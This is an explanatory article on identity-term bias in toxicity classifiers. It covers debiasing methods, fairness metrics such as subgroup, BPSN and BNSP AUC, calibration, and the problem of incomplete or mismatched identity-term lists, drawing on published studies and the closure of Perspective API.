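# Debiasing toxicity classifiers with lists of identity terms, and what happens when terms are missing or translated

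## Why toxicity classifiers flag harmless sentences about groups

A toxicity classifier is a computer model that scores how abusive a piece of text is. Publishers, forums and social media companies use these scores to delete comments, hold them for a human moderator, or decide which ones a moderator sees first. Toxicity covers all kinds of rudeness and insults, including hate speech, which is abuse aimed at a social group.

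Toxicity classifiers are known to often give high scores to harmless sentences that just name a group, because they treat the name itself as a sign of abuse. Words that name a social group or its members, such as "Muslim", "lesbian" or "women", are called identity terms. A classifier has identity-term bias if it does worse on texts that mention some of these terms than on comparable texts that do not. One much-studied remedy relies on a list of identity terms that someone has to write. It measures how much these terms affect a prediction and penalises that effect during training.

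Developers build a toxicity classifier by collecting comments, having people label each one, and adjusting the model until its scores match the labels, rather than by writing rules about what counts as abuse. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Raters were asked to mark a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. The trained model scores any new text from 0 to 1, and whoever deploys it can choose the score above which a text counts as toxic.

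A harmless text that scores above the threshold is a false positive, and an abusive one that scores below it is a false negative. *Machines Get It Wrong*, Todesco's article on the work of Bocconi University researcher Debora Nozza, gives two examples of harmless text that a site could delete if it removes whatever its classifier flags: the compliment "what a brilliant woman" and an LGBT+ association's announcement of a Gay Pride event. Such deletions would silence the people the system was meant to protect. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which wrongful removal of posts about disability led people to censor themselves and withdraw from platforms. False negatives leave people exposed to abuse, which can also drive them away.

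The same biased model can do different amounts of harm depending on how a site uses its scores. Suppose a model scores every comment containing "gay" above the threshold. Dixon and colleagues point out that if a site deletes those comments, it becomes hard to discuss any topic where the word would naturally come up. If moderators instead check the highest-scoring comments first and then publish them, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others, which is unfair to the other writers. If the site publishes comments in batches, there may be no unfairness.

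### How a word becomes a sign of abuse

Abuse is rare in ordinary text. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022, and found that on average 0.7% were hate speech. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 tweets would contain about 70 hateful ones, which is very little to train on. Some researchers therefore search for keywords that tend to accompany abuse, and others collect posts from sites where it is common, such as Gab, a social network popular with the far right, or the white supremacist forum Stormfront.

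Both shortcuts distort the data. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined six datasets and found that none was a purely random sample. One popular collection of tweets contained many sexist remarks about women as football commentators. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this collection and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned "football" or "sport". It marked 70% of them as abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were.

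What happened with "football" can also happen with identity terms, because people who attack a group usually name it. In another of the six datasets, the word "Jew" occurs 256 times, and almost 80% of those mentions are in abusive posts. A model could flag every post containing the word and usually be right on that data, without having learned anything about antisemitism.

Keyword searches are only part of the cause. The Wikipedia comments are much closer to a random sample, yet Dixon and colleagues still found some identity terms heavily over-represented in the toxic ones.

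| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% |

In the test comments from the same source, 9.6% were toxic. If the training comments were similar, roughly 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). The same calculation for "atheist" gives about 9%, no more than the average. So the imbalance varies widely between terms, and it will be different in data from another source.

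Early versions of the model gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score because they treated the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity. Dixon and colleagues note that a network of this type can use context. But the training data had too few harmless comments with the word "gay" for this shortcut to cause many errors, so training did not push the model to use the surrounding words. The sentence's short length probably also raised its score, since toxic comments on Wikipedia tend to be short.

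### A stronger model with the same fault

Much of the later work starts from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is trained on a large body of unlabelled text by predicting hidden words, and so learns a lot about how words combine. To turn it into a toxicity classifier, researchers add a small output layer and continue training on labelled comments. This second round, called fine-tuning, needs far fewer examples than training from scratch.

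Models with a better grasp of context can still misclassify a sentence because of a single word. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) gives two texts containing the word "black" that a fine-tuned BERT classified as hate speech. One is a New York Times sentence saying that for many Africans the most threatening ethnic hatred is "black against black". The other is a Gab post that calls black people the most backward race in the world.

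Kennedy and colleagues trained a model on Gab posts and used attribution to score how much each word contributed to its predictions. The simplest form of attribution hides a word, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. They used a refinement called Sampling-and-Occlusion (SOC), which also varies the neighbouring words. The twenty words with the highest average attribution included slurs, as expected, but also "jews", "mosques", "islam", "mexican" and "muslim".

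Commercial products have had the same problem. In 2024 Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Words like "gay", "jews" and "hindu" were among the biggest contributors to false positives. In the worst case they report, Google's text moderation service received 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them toxic, and flagged 385.

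A classifier that relies on identity terms also has little evidence of toxicity when an attack doesn't use them. Hartmann and colleagues found that all five services missed a lot of implicit hate speech, which uses stereotypes or insinuation. On ToxiGen, a dataset made up largely of such statements, Jigsaw's service wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the toxic ones. It missed so many partly because of the choice of threshold, since it still scored a toxic text above a harmless one about 83% of the time. The services may have changed since these tests.

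### Early remedies, and the list behind each

To correct this imbalance, Dixon and colleagues listed 51 common identity terms by hand, picked those with the most lopsided counts, and added harmless text until the toxic share of texts containing each term matched that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments because their model was sensitive to length. The 4,620 added samples came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were non-toxic. When they had 1,000 samples labelled as a check, 99.5% were non-toxic.

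The added text made false positive rates vary less from term to term, but most of the variation remained: the measure of it fell from 74.1 to 52.9. Overall accuracy in ranking comments barely changed. A control model with the same number of randomly chosen additions showed no improvement (77.7), so the gain came from the choice of text, not the amount.

A cruder approach is to delete identity terms from the text, both in training and in use. Kennedy and colleagues tried this with 25 terms as a baseline for their own method, using a BERT model trained on Gab posts. Its accuracy on New York Times articles that contained the terms, and that they assumed to be free of hate speech, rose from 78% to 90%. But the share of hate speech it caught in Gab posts fell from 67% to 60%. Such a drop is to be expected, because whether a sentence is hateful often depends on whom it is about, and deletion removes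 that information. For a BERT model trained on Stormfront, deleting ten terms barely changed accuracy on the newspaper articles, which was already 92% without deletion.

Swapping keeps the identity terms in the training data but is meant to make them uninformative. For a training sentence with "she", researchers add a copy with "he" and the same label, so that neither word predicts abuse better than the other. This is straightforward for gender, but for religions and nationalities researchers have to choose a counterpart, and the swapped sentence may no longer make sense or deserve the same label. Hartmann and colleagues faced a similar choice when they swapped terms in test sentences for their audit, and settled on 34 pairs.

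All of these methods need a list of identity terms. If a term is missing, nobody collects harmless examples of it, deletes it or finds a counterpart for it. Dixon and colleagues saw this as a limitation of their work and hoped to avoid compiling the list by hand, either by finding the affected terms automatically or by using a method that needs no list. They were also uneasy about words like "black" and "white", which have many uses unrelated to people. Nozza adds, in Todesco's article, that identity vocabulary keeps changing, so a fixed list goes out of date.

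### Classifiers in late 2026

Fine-tuned models are still widely used, now alongside large language models that an operator prompts (instructs in plain words) to judge a text. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a review of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025. Just over 55% of the studies used large language models or transformers, the family that includes BERT. Only 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias.

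Prompting a language model saves the operator the work of collecting labelled data, but it has tended to score lower than trained systems on standard tests. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, compared systems on 17 hate speech and toxicity tasks. A prompted GPT5-mini averaged 55.3 out of 100, while the best published system for each task, usually a relative of BERT, averaged 68.5. Their own fairly small language model, trained on about 650,000 examples from 36 datasets, averaged 70.3. The gap probably overstates the advantage of trained systems, because each dataset has its own labelling conventions, which a prompted model has had no chance to learn, and because GPT5-mini is a small model from an earlier generation.

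The public models that Tonneau and colleagues tested did badly on real traffic, whether they were trained for the task or prompted. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks hateful posts above the rest, was 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random day of tweets. The trained models generally beat the two prompted ones, which were small and dated from 2024. Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, did better on average than the best open-source models but was still weak.

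Perspective has been the field's standard tool for most of a decade. Jigsaw launched it in February 2017 as a service that websites could query automatically. Campus Technology's *Google Debuts Troll-Fighting AI Tool to Moderate Online Comments* (2017) reports that it learned from hundreds of thousands of comments labeled by human reviewers. By that September, *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) was reporting critics' warnings that it could promote sexism and racism. Its use still grew, and in 2021 Jigsaw announced that it was handling 500 million requests a day.

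Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026. In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and it offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers in *Bye Bye Perspective API* to assess what the closure means for research. Of these, 83 tested Perspective or compared other systems against it, 50 used it to measure the tone of online discussion, 29 used it to filter training text for language models, and 61 used it to grade or probe language models. The remaining 18 were critiques.

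Much of that work is now hard to check. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers, and when other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Perspective also flagged LGBTQIA+ content and African-American English too often, so language models trained on text it had filtered were trained on less of both. Researchers then used Perspective to judge how toxic those models were. Before the shutdown, the 2026 review's team saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that later tools can be compared against them.

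Perspective API has no obvious successor. According to a reply in the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, customers of the forum software Discourse already use prompted language models, which they can adapt to their own community's norms. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but it too can change without notice. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and its documentation includes a warning about bias "towards already vulnerable minority groups".

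## Measuring identity-term bias before and after debiasing

Researchers need a purpose-built test to measure a classifier's identity-term bias before and after debiasing. An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data and has the same imbalances, so a model that relies on identity terms can still do well on it. Different terms also occur in very different contexts, as Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini point out in *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection* (2019), so a gap between two terms' error rates may come from the surrounding text.

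Researchers commonly measure identity-term bias with three kinds of text: artificial sentences that differ only in the identity term, real texts that mention particular groups, and real comments in which one group is swapped for another.

### Template tests

A template test compares identity terms by putting each one into the same sentence frames, some toxic and some harmless. Dixon and colleagues generated 77,000 sentences this way, half of them toxic. "Canadian", for example, produces the harmless "I am a Canadian person, ask me anything" and the toxic "Canadian people are gross and universally terrible". The sentences for "gay" are otherwise identical, so if the model makes more mistakes on them, the term must be responsible. The frame determines the label, so nobody has to annotate the sentences.

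To sum up the results, Dixon and colleagues chose a score threshold and calculated

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR(t)|

Here FPR is the share of all harmless sentences that the model flags, FPR(t) is the same share for sentences with the term t, and the sum runs over all terms. If the model treats every term alike, the sum is zero. The false negative equality difference is the equivalent sum for toxic sentences that the model misses. Longer test lists tend to give larger sums, so the figures can only be compared within one test. Dixon and colleagues reduced the false positive sum from 74.1 to 52.9 by adding harmless text. Both totals are higher than a single model could reach with about 50 terms, probably because each adds up the results from ten trained copies of a model.

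Templates are short and repetitive, and results can depend on their wording. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took five templates from a later version of the same test and wrote 43 variants with a similar meaning, such as "can be described as a" in place of "is a". They ran both sets through RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, which they had trained on Wikipedia comments. With the new wording, the false positive equality difference fell from 7.69 to 5.78, while the false negative equality difference rose from 1.22 to 2.77. Rewording alone cut the false positive figure by 25%, almost as much as the 29% that Dixon and colleagues achieved by debiasing. It still makes sense to compare two models on the same templates, but the improvement might be larger or smaller with other sentences. The totals also depend mostly on one template,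 which produced about 72,000 of the 75,700 original sentences.

### Real texts that mention groups

The simplest test on real text is to collect passages that mention identity terms from a source unlikely to contain abuse, and count how many the model flags. Kennedy and colleagues did this with New York Times articles. It is a good check for false positives in natural language, but a model that never flagged anything would get a perfect score, so researchers also need a test that contains abuse. News articles are also very different from most text that a moderation system handles.

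Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, built a test that covers both kinds of error. For its dataset, known as Civil Comments, they had people label 1.8 million comments from online forums for toxicity, and 450,000 of these also for the groups mentioned. Human readers can recognise a reference to gay people in "same-sex marriage", or to atheists in "people who do not believe in any god", that a search for identity terms would miss. The labelling is expensive and the labels are noisier than those of templates, but the results are a better guide to how a model will perform in use.

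Borkan and colleagues used these comments to compare the first version of Perspective with a later one, whose developers had added harmless text to the training data, as Dixon and colleagues proposed. The real comments revealed more bias than a template test did, although mostly the same groups had the worst results. The later version did better on templates and on real comments of under 100 characters, but results changed much less across comments of all lengths. Most of the added text was short, like the template sentences, so a template test alone would have overstated the improvement.

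### Swapping one group for another

In a swap test, researchers change the identity term in a real comment, for example from "Muslim" to "Christian", and see how much the score changes. This is the most direct way to find out whether a prediction depends on which group a comment is about, and it needs no toxicity labels.

Swapping one identity term for another should sometimes change the toxicity score. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) gives the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", where only the first is a common insult. Requiring equal scores for such pairs could harm the more vulnerable group, so researchers have to leave them out, but there is no perfect rule for finding them.

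Swapping similar identity terms can also fail to reveal bias. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that Perspective's scores changed little on average when one religion replaced another. This may be because Perspective treated all mentions of religion as similarly toxic. Swapping religions would miss that problem, which a comparison with text on other subjects can detect. More varied rewrites, including some by a language model, seemed harder for Perspective than simple word swaps.

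### Every test has its own list

All these tests depend on a list of identity terms, which may have the same gaps as the list used in training. A template test covers only the terms its designers put into the templates, a news test only the terms its designers searched for, and a swap test only the terms that have a counterpart. Even the people who labelled Civil Comments chose from a fixed set of groups, with an "other" option in each category.

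If the same person writes both the debiasing list and the test list, or copies them from the same source, a forgotten group will be missing from both. The model may then keep its bias against that group and still score well on the test. Nozza and colleagues left out words for women that occurred fewer than three times in their data, because they wanted to study terms the model had been trained on. That was reasonable for their purpose, but rare words are also easy to forget when writing a term list.

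A test list can also match the training list too closely. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) note in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* that scores improve somewhat unfairly when developers add training text for the terms used in the test. Researchers need to test terms that were not on the training list to find out how well debiasing carries over to them.

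### Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC

Error rates depend on the threshold, which differs from site to site, so many researchers use AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 (or 100%) means the model ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

Borkan and colleagues define three versions of AUC for each identity term or group. They call the test texts that mention the term or group the subgroup, and the rest of the test set the background.

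| Score | Toxic texts from | Harmless texts from | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | subgroup | subgroup | The model can't tell toxic from harmless texts about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | background | subgroup | Harmless texts about the group score too high, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | subgroup | background | Toxic texts about the group score too low, so false negatives are likely |

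Suppose two toxic background texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless subgroup texts score 0.7 and 0.2. Pairing each toxic text with each harmless one gives four pairs. The toxic text scores higher, as it should, in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the BPSN AUC is 0.75.

The example also includes two toxic subgroup texts with scores of 0.95 and 0.8, and two harmless background texts with scores of 0.3 and 0.1. Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1, because the toxic subgroup texts score higher than all the harmless ones. The model can tell toxic from harmless among texts that mention the group, but mentioning the group seems to raise scores.

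The first version of Perspective showed this pattern in the template test. For "homosexual", subgroup AUC was 0.98 and BNSP AUC was 1.0, but BPSN AUC was only 0.43, meaning that a harmless sentence with this word scored higher than a toxic sentence with another term more often than not. In the later version, BPSN AUC rose to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

A term can also raise scores without making harmless texts score higher than toxic ones. To detect this, Borkan and colleagues compare the scores of harmless texts that contain the term with those of other harmless texts, and do the same for toxic texts. In the first version of Perspective, "queer" had a BPSN AUC of 0.99, yet harmless sentences containing it scored higher than other harmless sentences about 78% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

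These scores replaced pinned AUC, an earlier measure from Dixon and colleagues that mixed a term's texts with an equally large sample of the whole test set. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, showed that pinned AUC can overstate or understate bias when some groups have a larger share of toxic texts than others. This problem affects real comments but not balanced templates. In Civil Comments, 8% of all comments are toxic, compared with 28% of those that mention homosexuality.

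### Why the averages can hide the type of error

Papers often report the average of each score over all terms. If every term fills the same templates, average BPSN AUC and average BNSP AUC are equal. Suppose P(u, t) is the probability that a toxic sentence with the term u scores higher than a harmless sentence with the term t. The BPSN AUC of t is the average of P(u, t) over all other terms u, and its BNSP AUC is the average of P(t, u) over the same terms. Averaging either score over all t gives the average of P over all ordered pairs of different terms.

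For example, P(Muslim, gay) counts towards the BPSN AUC of "gay" and the BNSP AUC of "Muslim". Averaging either metric over all terms includes every such pair exactly once, with equal weight, so the two averages are equal. The only condition is that the number of toxic sentences is the same for every term, and so is the number of harmless ones.

The results of Attanasio and colleagues support this. On their misogyny templates, unmitigated BERT averages 66.62% on both scores in English and 47.54% on both in Italian. The two averages are also identical for every other model with published scores on these tests. On the 50-term test from Dixon and colleagues, the two averages differ slightly for some models (71.43% and 71.25% in one case). This may be because some terms overlap, since a sentence with "African American" also contains "African" and "American".

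As a result, the averages don't show whether a model tends to flag harmless texts or miss toxic ones. For example, a test might have 11 terms, and a model might rank everything correctly except that a harmless sentence with "gay" has only a 50% chance of scoring lower than a toxic sentence with another term. BPSN AUC is then 0.5 for "gay" and 1 for each of the other ten terms, an average of 0.955. BNSP AUC is 1 for "gay" and 0.95 for each of the others, because a tenth of their comparisons involve harmless sentences with "gay". This average is also 0.955.

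A second model has the opposite fault. It scores toxic sentences with "gay" too low, so they have only a 50% chance of scoring higher than harmless sentences with other terms. Both of its averages are also 0.955, so nobody could use these figures to tell the two models apart, even though the first would silence gay people and the second would leave them exposed to abuse.

Reporting the scores for each term solves this. Another option is a power mean with a negative exponent, which gives more weight to low scores. Nozza and colleagues raised each score to the power of −5, averaged the results and raised that average to the power of −1/5. For the first imaginary model, this gives 0.76 for BPSN AUC and 0.95 for BNSP AUC. The lower BPSN AUC correctly indicates a problem with false positives.

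The choice of average can also affect whether debiasing appears to work. When Nozza and colleagues added harmless tweets to their training data, a combined bias score based on the ordinary average rose from 0.641 to 0.654. With the power mean, it went from 0.594 to 0.593, which suggests that the worst-affected terms gained little.

### Gaps between groups and individual unfairness

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested models on real comments that mention black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews. They measured the gap in false positive rates within each of these three sets as

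gap = Σ |FPR(g) − average FPR|

where the sum runs over the groups g and the average is that of the groups' rates. If a model wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments about Muslims and 4% each of those about Christians and Jews, the average is 6% and the gap is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 points. They calculated gaps in false negative rates and accuracy in the same way.

For swap tests they used individual unfairness:

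IU(x) = |f(x) − average of f(x′)|

Here f(x) is the probability that the model assigns to its prediction for the comment x. Each copy x′ replaces the group in x with another group, and f(x′) is the probability of that same prediction for the copy. The average is over these copies. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims a 0.8 probability of being toxic, the Christian version 0.5, and the Jewish version 0.7. The copies average 0.6, so individual unfairness is 0.2. The overall result is the average individual unfairness over all comments.

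The formula has two weaknesses. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so if the copies had scored 0.6 and 1.0, individual unfairness would be zero. The formula also ignores the correct labels, so a model that gave every comment the same score would appear perfectly fair.

Debiasing can improve one of these measures and worsen another. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT on comments about race and swapped copies of those comments, individual unfairness fell from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but the gap in false positive rates rose from 0.50 to 5.88 and the gap in false negative rates rose from 10.04 to 18.45. None of the six established debiasing methods they tried on BERT reduced bias on every measure for race, gender and religion alike.

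The gaps between groups also seem unstable. When Wang and colleagues ranked models by these gaps on one sample of comments, the ranking predicted the order on the test set no better than chance. Individual unfairness was much more consistent across samples.

Wang and colleagues found that the average attribution of identity terms is not a reliable way to choose between models trained with an attribution penalty, even though the penalty is meant to reduce it. Measuring individual unfairness on 200 to 500 comments was a better guide to which model was fairest.

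### Calibration and thresholds

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all of a model's scores would leave every AUC unchanged, but a site that deletes comments scoring above 0.5 would no longer delete any. Sites that act on the scores also need them to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of comments scoring around 0.8 are toxic.

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, measured the calibration of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on Civil Comments. The study used expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into score ranges and averages the difference between predicted and actual rates. The error was 0.010 for comments that mention no group, and between 0.029 and 0.134 higher for the eight groups tested. The largest gap was for comments about Jewish people, but it was based on only 83 comments.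 Small samples inflate this measure because chance differences count as errors, so part of that gap may be noise.

Surana then gave comments from rarer groups more weight in training. BPSN AUC improved for all eight groups, and for comments about white people it rose from 0.780 to 0.884. But calibration got worse, and the calibration gap for these comments grew from 0.077 to 0.232. The model also scored 3.8% of the harmless ones above 0.99, up from none. A site that automatically deletes only near-certain cases would delete some harmless comments that it used to leave up. Another method, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, removed the clear differences in calibration between groups, but only by making calibration poor for all of them. Surana didn't test an attribution penalty, so it may or may not have similar side effects.

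Abstention, which leaves uncertain cases to human moderators, did not help all groups equally. When the ordinary model classified only the 70% of comments it was most confident about, its error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. But the rate for comments about white people was still 11 points higher than for comments that mention no group, because the model was confident in many of its errors. Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced the difference in error rates for comments about white people only from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and increased it for comments about Muslims from 9.3 to 11.2 points.

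## Building the term list and checking its coverage

An attribution penalty applies only to the words on its term list, so whoever writes the list largely decides which groups benefit from the debiasing. Published English lists range from ten words to several hundred. Researchers have taken the words from their data, a thesaurus or earlier papers, or come up with their own.

### Where the published lists came from

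Kennedy and colleagues started from their data. They trained a simple classifier on Gab posts that counts the words in each post, ignores their order and learns one weight per word. A high weight means that the word makes the classifier more likely to call a post hateful. From the words with the highest weights, they picked 25 that identify a group:

- **Religion:** muslim, muslims, islam, islamic, allah, jew, jews, jewish, religion
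- **Race and nationality:** black, blacks, white, whites, brown, africans, mexican, race
- **Gender and sexuality:** woman, women, gay, lesbian, homosexual, homosexuality, transgender
- **Politics:** democrat

For Stormfront they kept only the ten words that also strongly predicted hate there: "jew", "jews", "jewish", "muslim", "islam", "black", "blacks", "brown", "mexican" and "homosexual". The 15 dropped words include "gay", "women" and "transgender", so a list that suits one site may not suit another. Some of the difference may be chance, because the Stormfront training set had only about half as many hateful examples. This shortcut also couldn't add words, so any that strongly predicted hate on Stormfront but not on Gab would have been left out.

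A word-count classifier and BERT can give the most weight to different words. When Kennedy and colleagues ranked words by their average attribution in BERT, "mosques" came fourth and "muhammad" fifteenth, and neither is on the list. The top 20 also included "nitrous" and "niro", probably because BERT splits rare words into pieces and these two share a piece with a racial slur. A person still has to decide which words from such a ranking belong on the list.

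Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, wrote their list by hand for a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. They give five example terms with their average attributions to the toxicity score before debiasing: 0.272 for "gay", 0.085 for "homosexual", 0.071 for "queer", 0.030 for "teenage" and 0.012 for "lesbian". The average for all words was close to zero. The bias against different terms on one list can therefore vary more than twentyfold. Liu and Avci compare writing the list by hand to writing a blacklist and accept that it has the same drawbacks.

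Dixon and colleagues wrote their list of identity terms by hand. The 50-term version that Attanasio and colleagues reprint covers sexuality, gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, age and disability.

Nozza and colleagues needed only words for women, so they looked up synonyms for "woman" in an online thesaurus, added plurals and dropped words that rarely appeared in their tweets. This left twelve words: "woman", "women", "girl", "girls", "lady", "ladies", "mother", "daughter", "sister", "wife", "girlfriend" and "she". They used them to build a template test.

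The largest vocabulary, which Wang and colleagues combined from two earlier papers, has 222 words for each gender, but it covers only the seven groups in their tests.

### A worked coverage check

The simplest way to calculate coverage is to count how many terms on the test list are also on the term list:

coverage = |S ∩ T| / |T|

Here S is the term list, T is the test list, S ∩ T is the set of terms on both, and the bars give the number of terms in a set. Attanasio et al. print the lists from Kennedy et al., Nozza et al. and Dixon et al. in an appendix, so anyone can do this calculation. The overlap matters for interpreting their experiments, in which they trained BERT with Kennedy et al.'s list and tested it on the other two.

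Only two of the 12 terms on Nozza's list, "woman" and "women", are also on Kennedy's, so coverage is 17%. Each term fills the same templates, which gives 122 sentences per term. Of the 1,464 test sentences, 244 contain a listed word and 1,220 contain a word for women that the penalty was not applied to.

Coverage of Dixon's list is 9 out of 50, or 18%:

| Kind of group | Test terms from Dixon and colleagues | Also on the Gab list from Kennedy and colleagues |
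|---|---|---|
| Gender and sexuality (14) | lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, trans, queer, lgbt, lgbtq, homosexual, straight, heterosexual, male, female, nonbinary | lesbian, gay, transgender, homosexual |
| Ethnicity and nationality (17) | black, white, african, african american, european, american, canadian, mexican, hispanic, latino, latina, latinx, asian, chinese, japanese, indian, middle eastern | black, white, mexican |
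| Religion (8) | christian, muslim, jewish, buddhist, catholic, protestant, sikh, taoist | muslim, jewish |
| Age (8) | old, older, young, younger, teenage, millenial, middle aged, elderly | none |
| Disability (3) | blind, deaf, paralyzed | none |

Kennedy's list has no words for bisexual people, Asians, Latinos, Christians, Sikhs, older people or disabled people. Using only the ten Stormfront terms would reduce coverage to 5 of the 50 terms on Dixon's list and none of the terms on Nozza's.

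A coverage check that compares two lists can't reveal a group missing from both. Neither Kennedy's list nor Dixon's contains "hindu", although Hartmann and colleagues found it among the biggest causes of false positives in commercial services. Both lists also omit immigrants, refugees and Roma. Dixon's 50 terms leave out "atheist" and "feminist", although Dixon and colleagues had counted how often both words appeared in their training data.

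Fourteen of Kennedy's 25 terms, including "jews", "muslims", "blacks" and "islam", are on neither test list, so neither test shows directly whether the penalty worked for them.

Counting terms suits a template test, where each term appears equally often. On a real site, counting mentions makes more sense. If "woman" and "women" made up 600 of every 1,000 uses of Nozza's 12 terms, Kennedy's list would cover 60% of the mentions, though it contains only 17% of the terms. If most of the mentions were "she", it might cover less than 17% of them.

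Even a listed term has no effect if it never occurs in the training texts, because the penalty is calculated only for texts that contain a listed word. Liu and Avci's classifier also had no separate vocabulary entry for words that occurred fewer than five times, so it couldn't learn anything specific about them. A good check therefore includes counting how often each listed term occurs in the training data.

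### Which words to include

Which groups to include depends on what the list is for. A list for a misogyny classifier can reasonably cover only words for women, but a general moderation system needs terms for many more groups. Groups that people attack less often, such as white people or Christians, may also belong on the list, because Surana's model made many errors on comments about white people and because a swap test needs a counterpart for each term.

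Software that matches whole words treats each form of a word as a separate term. Kennedy's list has "jew", "jews" and "jewish", but it has "mexican" without "mexicans", "gay" without "gays", and "africans" without "african". Counting all forms of a word as one term would raise its coverage of Dixon's list to 10 out of 50, because "africans" would then match "african".

Dixon's terms are nearly all adjectives, probably because they had to fit into sentences like "I am a Canadian person". This would explain why the list has "female" but not "woman". Three of the terms, such as "middle eastern", are two words long, so software that checked one word at a time would miss them.

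Spelling mistakes have the same effect as missing forms. The list in Kennedy's appendix has "democat" for "democrat", and the reprint of Dixon's list has "millenial" for "millennial". If the software used these spellings, it would miss the correctly spelled words.

Some identity terms, such as "white", "black", "brown", "straight", "race", "old" and "blind", also have common uses unrelated to social groups. Penalising a model's reliance on these words in training probably does little harm even when they are used in other senses, since "straight" in "go straight to hell" is not evidence of abuse either. The ambiguity is more of a problem when testing a model. Kennedy and colleagues drew a balanced sample of 12,500 New York Times articles containing their 25 terms, or about 500 per term. Some of the articles for "race", "white" and "brown" were probably about elections, the White House and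 people called Brown. A model could classify these correctly without learning that mentions of groups can be harmless.

Kennedy and colleagues deliberately included words in their term list that identify a group in a wider sense. "Democrat" names a political affiliation, which many definitions of hate speech leave out. "Allah", "islam", "religion" and "homosexuality" don't name people. But people who attack Muslims often write about Islam, so a classifier can learn to treat "islam" as a sign of abuse, just as it does "muslim". If the aim is to stop the classifier from flagging harmless discussion of a group, such words belong on the list. By that reasoning, "mosques" and "muhammad" should have been on it too.

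People's names can indicate a group without stating it, but they are a poor substitute for identity terms. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) cites published research in which the surnames "Harris" and "Robinson" are on both the list of black names and the list of white names. The lists came from US census data, which can't separate the two groups by surname.

A slur is usually evidence of abuse, so penalising a classifier for relying on slurs could teach it to miss attacks. Wang and colleagues left out comments containing slurs for this reason, and Kennedy's list has none. In a separate experiment, Liu and Avci instead rewarded the classifier for relying on a list of toxic words, which improved accuracy when there was little training data.

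Slurs and identity terms are not always easy to tell apart. Attanasio and colleagues quote tweets whose writers jokingly apply an insult for women to themselves or mention it while praising a song. Annotators had labelled these tweets as harmless, but BERT flagged them with and without the penalty. Ordinary identity terms can also be insults, as in "That's so gay". Liu and Avci acknowledge that their penalty reduces the word's influence on the classifier's output in these cases too. No list of single words can solve this problem, because the same word needs different treatment in different sentences.

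### How far researchers' lists disagree

Among the lists from Kennedy, Dixon and Nozza and their colleagues, Dixon's and Nozza's have no terms in common, so no term appears on all three. The lists differ partly because they have different purposes, but researchers who want words for the same group also choose very different ones.

Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Most of these papers were not about toxicity. Many measured bias in word embeddings, which represent each word as a series of numbers based on the words that occur near it. To test whether a collection of texts portrays women negatively, a researcher takes a list of words for women and measures how close their embeddings are to those of unpleasant words.

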